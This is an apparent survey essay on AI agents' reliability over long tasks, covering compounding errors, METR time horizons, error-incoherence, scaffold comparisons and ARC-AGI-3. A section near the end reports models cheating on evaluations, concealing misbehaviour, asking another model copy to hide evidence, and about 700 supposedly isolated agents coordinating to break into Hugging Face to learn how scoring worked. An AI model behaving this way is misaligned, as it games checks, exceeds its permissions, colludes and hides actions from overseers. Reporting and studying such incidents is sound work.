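Reinforcement learning on whole chains can make a model more likely to finish a long task, but longer chains still give it more chances to make a mistake. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used this to argue against language models at a New York University debate in March 2023. If every token has a small chance of taking the answer off course, and the model can't recover, the chance of a correct answer shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. One of his slides was titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", where "autoregressive" means that the model produces each token from the ones before it.

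Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, put the argument into a formula with two simplifying assumptions. Each step succeeds with the same probability $p$, whatever happened before, and a single error ruins the task. The chance of completing $t$ steps is then $p^t$, which falls to a chosen success rate $s$ at a length of

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Accuracy per step | Length completed half of the time | Chance of completing 1,000 steps |
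|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | Practically zero |
| 99% | 69 steps | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 37% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 90% |

Sinha and colleagues argue that small gains in single-step accuracy greatly increase the number of steps a model can complete. A model with 99% accuracy per step, an excellent score on most tests, has almost no chance of completing 1,000 steps and a 50% chance of completing 69. At 99.5% accuracy, the length it has a 50% chance of completing rises to 138 steps. At 99.75% it is 277, and at 99.9% it is ten times the original 69. Anyone who tested only single steps would think that progress had nearly stopped.

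The formula doesn't settle the argument, because its assumptions may not hold. Suppose a model makes an error on 1% of steps but corrects nine out of ten of those errors. Its effective error rate is 0.1%, so it has a 50% chance of completing 693 steps. Without corrections, it would have the same chance of completing only 69. The result also depends on what counts as a step. Most tokens in a long answer could change without making the answer wrong, so the number of risky decisions may be much smaller than the number of tokens.

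### A running total

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumptions with a task for which they supply the whole plan, so the model can fail only in carrying it out. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. On each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

They first had seven open models, with 4 to 32 billion weights, answer without a chain of thought. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. This implies an average accuracy of no more than about 95.5% per turn, so accuracy must have dropped after the first turn. Part of the drop may come from harder arithmetic, since the first turn only adds a number to zero. But accuracy kept falling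 over later turns, which contradicts the assumption of a constant $p$.

One possible reason for the drop in accuracy is that the growing record of the conversation is harder to use. Another is that the model's earlier mistakes make new ones more likely. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's past answers in the record with a chosen mixture of right and wrong ones. With a fully correct record, accuracy on turn 100 was still lower than at the start for the smaller models, but nearly perfect for models with more than 200 billion weights. Errors in the record lowered accuracy further, including in the largest models.

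Sinha and colleagues call this "self-conditioning" and connect it to next-token prediction. A model trained to continue text should predict another wrong sum after a record full of them, much as it should predict another blunder from a weak chess player. LeCun's assumption of independent errors was too optimistic for these models. Self-conditioning can't cause the first error in a run, because there is no earlier error to copy, so it matters only on tasks where an agent could still recover from a mistake. The researchers also found signs of it in more realistic tests, including ALFWorld and GAIA.

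The reasoning versions of Qwen3 didn't have this problem. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have shifted them from continuing the text toward getting the answer right. A more mundane explanation is that the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works on each turn afresh. Cutting old turns out of the record also helped models without such training, which gives this explanation some support. Telling those models to check their own answers helped only partly.

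The researchers then gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, no model they tried managed more than six words. With one, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 384, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If GPT-5 had a constant error rate and never corrected itself, it could reach that length only by making about one error in 10,000 steps. It may well have made more errors and corrected some of them.

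Adding up a list is easier than most long tasks because a model can split the list into parts and add them in any order. In a real project, an early decision changes which later steps are available, so Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary for long real tasks but not sufficient. Still, a model that adds 2,176 numbers from a shuffled vocabulary without error is hard to reconcile with the claim that this kind of model will inevitably drift.

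### Length in human time

Real tasks don't divide into equal steps, so researchers need another unit of length. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, use the time that a skilled person needs. Their measure, METR's time horizon, takes three stages to calculate:

1. People with the relevant expertise attempt each task, and METR averages the times of the successful attempts. If nobody succeeds, it estimates a time.
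2. The AI agent attempts each task, usually several times, and a program scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of the human time.

The curve has the form

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time, $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls. With $h = 60$ minutes and $\beta = 1$, the agent succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

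A horizon of 12 hours refers to how long the tasks take a person, and the agent may finish them in a few minutes. It doesn't mean that the agent can do half of everything that takes a person 12 hours. The original 170 tasks came from software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. All were scored automatically, and none involved working with other agents.

### Whether agents have a half-life

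Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve for the same data. Suppose that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance:

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

This is LeCun's formula with human minutes in place of tokens. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The model also predicts that the horizon shrinks as users need more reliability, with the 80% horizon 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

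Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise. He took it as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them can make the whole task fail, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes.

People seemed to do better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded about half of the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate would give them a 0.4% success rate at 12 hours. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, which is the figure for six hours.) Their actual rate at 12 hours was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier failures, though he noted that a mixture of more and less skilled people would produce the same pattern.

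Newer agents fit the half-life model less well. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists values for three of them from METR's data file, as it stood in October 2026:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | | | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 0.19 |
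| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 70 minutes | 0.10 |

In 2026 Ord changed his mind and concluded that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on. An agent that has worked for five hours without failing would then be less likely to fail in the sixth hour than it was in the first. This would be the opposite of self-conditioning, and it would greatly improve the prospects for long tasks.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curve can't support this conclusion either. Suppose half of all tasks, whatever their length, had a half-life of 1 hour for some agent, and the other half had a half-life of 100 hours. The agent's failure rate would be constant within every task. But over the whole collection, its 50% horizon would be 4.9 hours and its 80% horizon about 43 minutes, which is close to what METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5. The failure rate seems to decline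 because the agent almost always fails long tasks of the harder kind, so nearly all of its successes on long tasks come from the easier kind. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

Zhao proves that every curve of METR's form is compatible with a failure rate that rises during each task. If the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for the three newer models in the table, the curve is also compatible with a constant failure rate.

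Repeated attempts at the same task give more evidence about whether the failure rate changes during the task. If the rate is constant, an agent is as likely to complete a one-hour task twice in a row as a two-hour task once. A curve of how often two attempts both succeed should therefore match the single-attempt curve, shifted one doubling toward shorter tasks. The shift is larger if the failure rate falls during a task and smaller if it rises.

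Zhao applied this test to METR's data. For the five most advanced models in METR's first release, the curve moved by less than one doubling. This held even when Zhao compared only attempts from different batches, which are less likely to share a set-up fault that makes them agree. In METR's later data, the result depends on how METR got the human times. The test does not show a declining failure rate for any model.

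A rising failure rate would bring back the pessimists' case, but Zhao's result may instead arise because human time is a loose guide to how hard a task is for an AI. In the extreme case, an agent would always solve some tasks and never solve the others, so requiring two successes instead of one wouldn't move the curve. METR's data lean noticeably this way. Zhao cites a count in which 83% of the sets of repeated attempts had the same result every time, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Much of the apparent gradual decay with length may therefore come from agents meeting more tasks they can't do. LeCun's argument is about random slips, so it barely applies to these failures.

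To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to vary the length of one task while keeping everything else the same. The running-total task does this, and its failure rate rose with length for models that answered directly.

### The trend and its latest readings

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) then enlarged the set of tasks and estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on the old tasks. The new figure is lower partly because the estimated horizons of older models went down and those of some recent models went up.

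Individual horizons are much less certain than the trend. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to about 61 hours. In January, Cotra predicted that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March she thought this far too cautious (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Still, Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. The task set has few very long tasks, the human times for many of them are educated guesses, and the best models already solve most of the set.

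*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a forum post, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. However, counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3.

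Human time may be an uneven scale for measuring AI progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped the assumption that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty for an AI. On 228 tasks and 26 models, difficulty hardly increased between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. An exponential trend in human time could hide periods of faster and slower progress.

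With GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR (2026) evaluated in June, the measurement more or less broke down. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model that METR had tested on the same basic scaffold, and the horizon depended on how METR scored those attempts:

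| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work because excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't regard any of the three values as robust. It judged from other test results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of competing models.

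Scoring a cheating attempt as a failure makes sense if the question is whether users can rely on the result. It may understate a model's competence at long tasks, since a model that takes a shortcut might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a success is worse, because the model would get credit for a task that takes a person a week when its shortcut may take only ten minutes.

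METR released new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays coverage by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement than on coding. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

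Agents succeed less often on real work than on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the share of the company's own research tasks that coding agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight. The type of work mattered at least as much as its length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

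Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 essay, argues from such data that METR's chart badly overstates what agents can do. Benchmarks need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, and this selects for tidy tasks. Naam also thinks the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. His case that the chart overstates agents' abilities is stronger than his case that the gap is growing. A success rate that doubles in seven months on two-to-four-hour tasks, and nearly triples on longer ones, is fast progress. Agents can succeed much more often on long tasks than before while still failing one short task in five.

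### Random and consistent errors

A success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails in the same way each time or in different ways. This matters for goal persistence because an agent with a wrong goal should fail consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this difference in *The Hot Mess of AI*. The title comes from a 2023 hypothesis by co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein that more intelligent entities behave less coherently. He based it on a survey in which one group of people ranked animals, organisations and machines by intelligence and another group ranked them by coherence.

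The researchers ran each model at least 30 times on the same question in most experiments, and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. A model that picks the same wrong option every time has only bias. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance, added up over all the questions:

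$$\text{Error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{Variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{Error}_i}$$

Because it is a share, it says nothing about how many errors there are:

| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 80% |
| Model B | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.01 | 90% |

Model B has a tenth of the error and about a ninth of the variance, so it is more consistent in absolute terms. Its error-incoherence is higher only because its bias fell by a larger factor than its variance.

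Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tasks were to answer multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), to work as an agent to fix reported bugs in real software (SWE-bench), and to answer questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected.

In every case, error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Because this could be explained by models reasoning longer about harder questions, the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. They split the attempts at each GPQA question at the median amount of reasoning, and those at each SWE-bench task at the median number of actions. The longer attempts had substantially higher error-incoherence, although the two groups had similar scores.

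This comparison controls for the difficulty of the question but not for what happened during the attempt. A model that gets confused halfway through will often write more, so the extra length may be a result of the confusion. Another of the paper's experiments gives some support to this explanation. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, a setting that lets them think for longer, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. If length itself made errors more random, a larger budget should have raised error-incoherence.

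On easy MMLU questions, errors were less incoherent in larger Qwen3 models than in smaller ones. On the hardest questions, the incoherence of errors stayed level or rose with model size, though this trend was noisy. Accuracy improved with size on questions of every difficulty.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers to imitate a hand-written optimiser, a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. They liken this to training a learned optimiser. Larger transformers had less bias and less variance, but bias fell faster, meaning that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. The transformers were trained by teacher forcing, so unlike reasoning models they had no practice in recovering from their own wrong steps. This makes the experiment weak evidence about how reasoning models fail.

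Averaging was the most effective remedy. The researchers took 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. Averaging eight answers from Model A above would cut its variance from 0.08 to 0.01 and its error-incoherence from 80% to 33%. An agent usually can't average actions such as sending an email, so it needs another way to correct itself as it goes, like the execution monitor that STRIPS had for Shakey.

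### Objections to the measure

Critics on the forum LessWrong objected to the paper's vocabulary and its broader conclusions. Calling a model "incoherent" suggests that it has no stable goal, but the paper's measure covers only the model's mistakes, so a model that rarely makes mistakes can still get a very high incoherence score.

Pass-or-fail tests make this problem easy to see. SWE-bench uses such tests to check the agent's code, and the paper compares the results with a perfect record. If a model passes one test with probability $q$, its error is $1-q$, its squared bias is $(1-q)^2$ and its variance is $q(1-q)$. Dividing the variance by the error leaves

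$$\text{Error-incoherence} = q$$

For a single test, then, error-incoherence equals the success rate, so a model that passes 99% of the time scores 99%. This is a good reason not to treat a high score as a sign of aimlessness. It can't explain the main finding about length, though, because harder tasks have lower success rates, which would push the score down.

An agent with a fixed goal can also make random errors. GPT-5's occasional slips in a sum of 2,000 numbers would count as variance, although it was trying to add them up every time. Conversely, a model that has learned a false fact can be consistently wrong without pursuing a wrong goal. The measure does detect some wrong goals. The CoinRun agent, which ran past the coin to the end of the level, would have high bias. But the maze agent that sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner would have high variance, even if it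 had two definite goals.

The choice of tasks also limits the conclusions. All the main tests have a known right answer, and a model with a hidden long-term aim, of the kind Carlsmith describes, would have no reason to get a science question wrong. The models tested date from summer 2025 and predate the agents with the longest horizons.

Hägele and colleagues concede much of this. In their blog post on the paper, they call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent" and in need of further study. They describe the link with long tasks as their most robust finding. They also accept that their method needs well-defined targets and so can reveal little about open-ended or hidden goals. They have changed the term from "incoherence" to "error-incoherence", though the older word remains in several of the paper's headings.

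Even with the narrower term, the paper still concludes in its abstract that future failures are less likely to involve consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal. The experiments make it less likely that the ordinary mistakes of 2025 reasoning models, on questions with clear answers, came from a consistent wrong goal, but they don't support the paper's conclusion for agents in general.

Hägele and colleagues make an important exception for badly specified objectives. They divide bias into the part that comes from a model missing its training objective and the part that comes from an objective that doesn't match what the designers wanted. They believe their own tasks had almost none of the second part. Where the objective is badly specified, they expect that part to dominate as models improve, because a more capable model will pursue the wrong target more reliably.

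### Persistence toward the wrong outcome

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR's August account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack's main purpose seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored, not to steal the answers. A month earlier, METR had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on tasks and concealed misbehaviour. It also reported that the incidents OpenAI had shared with it included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence.

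These agents were competent at long tasks and also persisted in pursuing a goal, and their failure wasn't random. However, 700 agents doing the same thing don't count as 700 independent observations, because they were exchanging messages and a few may have led the rest.

The goal is less clear. METR's conclusion fits best with pursuit of the score. An agent that training has rewarded for passing tests has good reason to learn how a test is marked, and the cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol follows the same pattern. This is roughly what Hägele and colleagues expected from a badly specified objective. The agents' behaviour counts somewhat against Turner's prediction that ordinary reinforcement learning won't reliably produce systems that choose the reward over the task, though "reliably" is a high standard, and about 500 of the 1,200 agents didn't take part.

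The agents may instead have taken an instruction too far. They were told to break into computer systems as part of an evaluation, and they may have treated everything they could reach as part of the exercise. METR thinks that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, which supports this reading. Concealment is harder to explain this way, because an agent that believes it is following instructions has no reason to hide its actions.

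A system has a goal of its own if it pursues that goal across different tasks, whether or not anyone has asked for it or is scoring the result. Neither of METR's accounts is good evidence of such a goal, because both concern agents that had a task and a scorer or monitor. The three explanations predict different things. If the agents are pursuing the score, the behaviour should disappear when they know that nobody will mark the result. If they are applying an instruction too broadly, stating its limits clearly should stop the behaviour. If they have a goal of their own, the behaviour should persist after both changes and recur in unrelated tasks.

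Such tests work only if agents behave the same way when they suspect they are being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation it was in. METR finds the model's fairly open misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because it suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would also have caught something worse. METR says it could become more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model might only have learned to avoid detection.

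## More compute or more explicit design: comparisons and arguments, 2025 to 2026

An agent's score on a long task depends on both the model and its scaffold, the software around the model. Researchers can measure the scaffold's contribution by keeping the model fixed and changing the scaffold. If better loops and planning steps still add a lot, there is a strong case for explicit design alongside training. If a short loop does as well as an elaborate one, most of the agent's ability is already in the model's weights.

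METR ran such a test in February 2026 because people suspected that its generic scaffolds made time horizons look too short. It compared those scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI tune for their own models. METR's scaffolds were a simple ReAct loop for Claude Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each action, several copies propose actions, and several more rate the proposals.

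METR then randomly resampled the results many times and recalculated the horizons each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its horizon.

The extra structure sometimes interfered with the task. In one run with Claude Code, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In Codex, GPT-5 often finished its work by offering further help, although no user was present. People usually check on both products during a task, so the products may perform better in ordinary use than in METR's fully automated tasks.

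*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found much the same with seven models and three scaffolds (also called harnesses). On the 45 hardest tasks, each scaffold came first with at least one model, and no two scaffolds differed on average. On a larger pool of tasks, Claude Code scored within two points of mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of only about 100 lines of Python. The study repeated its runs, so it could compare the gap between two scaffolds with the gap between two runs of the same scaffold. Many of the larger gaps in earlier work came from single runs.

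Scaffolds with similar success rates can use very different numbers of tokens. Vats and Golev (*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ICML 2026) ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 terminal tasks. Pass rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, and only the largest gap was clearly distinguishable from chance. Tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

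### When the scaffold matters more than the model

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026) analyzed results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which runs models in several scaffolds and records cost as well as accuracy. In the strongest cases, switching scaffolds cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of about 100. They estimate that better algorithms cut the price of a given level of performance about tenfold a year, so such a switch is worth roughly two years of algorithmic progress.

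They also tried to predict performance across 18 models and eight benchmarks. Price and the choice of benchmark explained about 52% of the variation. Adding the scaffold as a predictor improved the prediction more than adding the model.

This doesn't mean scaffolds generally matter more than models, because the share of variation a factor explains depends on how much that factor varies in the sample, and all 18 models were fairly strong. Adding GPT-2 would have made models look far more important. Controlling for price also removes some of the difference between models, because stronger models tend to cost more.

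Gundlach and colleagues point out two other limits of their comparisons. Most are with the same baseline, HAL's generalist scaffold, so a weak baseline would make the alternatives look good. Most alternatives were also specific to one benchmark and might not work as well elsewhere. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) illustrates how much the baseline matters with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 68% with SWE-agent, a scaffold for software engineering, and 34% with HAL's generalist scaffold.

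The effect of a scaffold also depends on the model. On *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a set of long office-style workflows in several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 92.3% of the time in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex. The open model GLM-5.1 varied by less than one point across four scaffolds.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, collects results consistent with the idea that stronger models need less help from their scaffolds. On real software bugs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent and 77.6% in a much richer one.

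But Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, made the same prediction before running his experiment, and the results went against it. He ran five models in a ReAct loop, in a planner-then-executor scaffold, and in a scaffold with separate planning, acting and rating roles. On the medium-length GAIA questions, the best and worst scaffolds for Claude Opus 4.7 were 28 points apart when he excluded runs affected by a software fault, and 14 points apart when he counted those runs as failures.

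However, the models ran with reasoning switched off, so a written planning step may have done what a chain of thought would normally do. The ReAct agents also had a web browser, while the others had a search tool and a text editor, so part of the gap may come from the tools.

### Memory on ARC-AGI-3

The most striking scaffold effects came from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The agent sees coloured 64×64 grids and can press a few buttons or click on squares. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it gets no instructions or stated objective, so it has to work out what its actions do, what counts as winning, and how to win. The score depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it needs compared with people.

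Language models did very badly on ARC-AGI-3 at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% on the semi-private games, which are not open to the public. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8% on those games and 13.3% on the 25 public ones.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this to the official scaffold, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. The scaffold also deleted the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters.

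OpenAI changed two settings. "Retained reasoning" kept the model's earlier reasoning in the record, and "compaction" summarised a long record instead of cutting off its beginning. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

ARC Prize replied that its official scores use a standard set-up without provider-specific settings so that comparisons are fair, according to The Decoder, a news site. By September, it was reporting two scores. Its Standard scaffold lets any model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter scaffold uses the provider's own memory features. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the scores on the semi-private games were:

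| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra benefited a great deal from more reasoning when it had only its own notes (Standard), but with the provider's memory (Provider Adapter) it solved nearly everything even at the lowest reasoning setting. Extra computation worked less well than memory here and cost more, at about $26,000 for the best Standard result and about $19,000 for the best Provider Adapter result.

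At maximum effort and with the provider's memory, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This is strong evidence that a trained network can discover rules and infer a goal without a task-specific planner. ARC Prize cautions that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) adds that players can work out many of the rules from changes on the screen, so the games don't test how an agent copes with a world too complex to model precisely.

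### Whether memory counts as explicit design

The ARC-AGI-3 results are a success for hand-built agents if the memory settings count as explicit design, and for training if those settings count as part of the trained model.

OpenAI says its models train with their earlier reasoning in the record. Let $o_t$ be what the agent observes on turn $t$, $z_t$ its private reasoning and $a_t$ its action. The trained policy is then

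$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1, z_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t, z_t)$$

The official scaffold removed $z_1$ to $z_{t-1}$, and later the oldest observations and actions too. This resembles erasing part of the Sokoban network's memory between moves. That network solved far fewer levels when Taufeeque and colleagues erased what its path channels had carried over, and leaving those channels intact would not amount to writing a planner by hand.

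Retaining reasoning is therefore best seen as part of running the trained policy properly. The setting supplies no facts about the games, no goal and no search procedure. Compaction involves more design, because people decide when to summarise and train the model to use the summary, but the model still writes the content. Both settings are human design in the broad sense Brooks meant in his reply to "The Bitter Lesson", but they aren't hand-specified agency in the sense of STRIPS, where programmers wrote the goal test and the planner.

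OpenAI's experiment doesn't prove that the match with training caused the gain, because the settings also gave the model more information, which could help any model. A better test would give the same settings to a model trained without them.

Polar, a system that trains models by reinforcement learning inside existing scaffolds, provides some evidence that familiarity with a scaffold matters. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports that this training raised one model's score by 0.6 points in Qwen Code, the scaffold made for it, and by 22.6 points in Codex. The model apparently had much more to learn about the unfamiliar scaffold. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that Claude models do unusually well in Claude Code for a similar reason, but they can't show it from their data.

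### Planners that the model writes

ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a scaffold that lets the model write and run code. Astra wrote a new set of tools for each game, including models of the rules, search algorithms, and programs that read the board. In a maze game with guards, it began with a program called `maze_solver.py`. It then added combat rules in a second program and moving patrols in a third, and used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened.

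The model's planning there was as explicit as in STRIPS, with readable code for the rules and the search, but gradient descent had produced the model that wrote the code. The code is also much better evidence of planning than a high score, because anyone can read it, move a wall in its map and see whether the route changes.

Jiayi Weng had tried something similar in *Learning Beyond Gradients* (2026), using Codex with an earlier model, GPT-5.4. Weng asked Codex to write programs that play games, without training a neural network. Codex ran each program, studied the scores and videos, edited the code and tried again.

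In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, an early version scored 387. It returned the ball reliably, but the ball got stuck in a loop that hit no new bricks. Codex added a rule that shifted the paddle's aim after a long spell without points, and the score rose to 507. A correction for fast, low balls raised it to 839, and changes for the end of the game raised it to 864, the maximum.

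For Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, Codex wrote a program that combines a rhythmic gait with short-range planning. At each step, the program tries dozens of small changes to the gait in a physics model and carries out the first action of the best sequence. It scored over 6,000, which Weng describes as typical of deep reinforcement learning.

Weng then ran the process on 57 Atari games without human help, six times per game. He compared the results with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, on a scale where 1 is a human player's score. After about a million steps of play, Codex's programs that read the screen had a median score of 0.32, clearly ahead of PPO. After nearly ten million steps, their median was 0.81, compared with about 0.88 and 0.92 for two versions of PPO at ten million.

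The early lead partly reflects GPT-5.4's training data, which presumably covered Breakout and controllers for walking robots, while PPO started with random weights. The comparison also leaves out the computation Codex used to read logs and write code. It shows that a language model can make hand-written rules much easier to write and maintain, but not that they take less computation overall than gradient descent.

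This method also did poorly on *Montezuma's Revenge*, on which MuZero scored zero. One run scored 400 points by replaying a fixed list of 86 compound moves without reacting to the screen. It completed a fairly long task without planning during play, but moving a single obstacle could make the sequence fail. Weng also can't imagine an agent recognising ordinary photographs with pure Python code and no neural network.

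### A general scaffold against a specialised one

If models can write their own planners, developers may no longer need to supply procedures for particular tasks. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) tested this in October using the same scaffold in every environment. The scaffold gives Codex a file system, a shell, Python and a description of the environment, and lets it decide whether to build a world model.

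One version told Codex to keep working until it had finished. Another told it to stop and report whenever it was unsure. A short script then reminded Codex of the goal and told it to carry on, without anyone reading the report. Rodionov compared both with a version that also handled restarts after a lost game, and with a specialised scaffold that organised the records by level and required a written model of the game. This scaffold supplied no extra rules or solutions.

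| Model and effort | Keep working | Stop and report | Scripted restarts | Specialised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6% | 34.9% | 45.9% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5% | 52.4% | 61.4% | 71.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8% | 77.3% | 84.6% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6% | 91.0% | 93.3% | 97.9% |

On the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, the specialised scaffold's lead over the stop-and-report version shrank from about 18 points with GPT-5.5 to 7 with the strongest setting of GPT-5.6 Sol. This doesn't show that specialised procedures are becoming useless as models improve, because scores can't go above 100% and higher scores leave less room for a lead. The specialised scaffold removed 28% of the stop-and-report version's shortfall from 100% in the first row of the table and 76% in the last.

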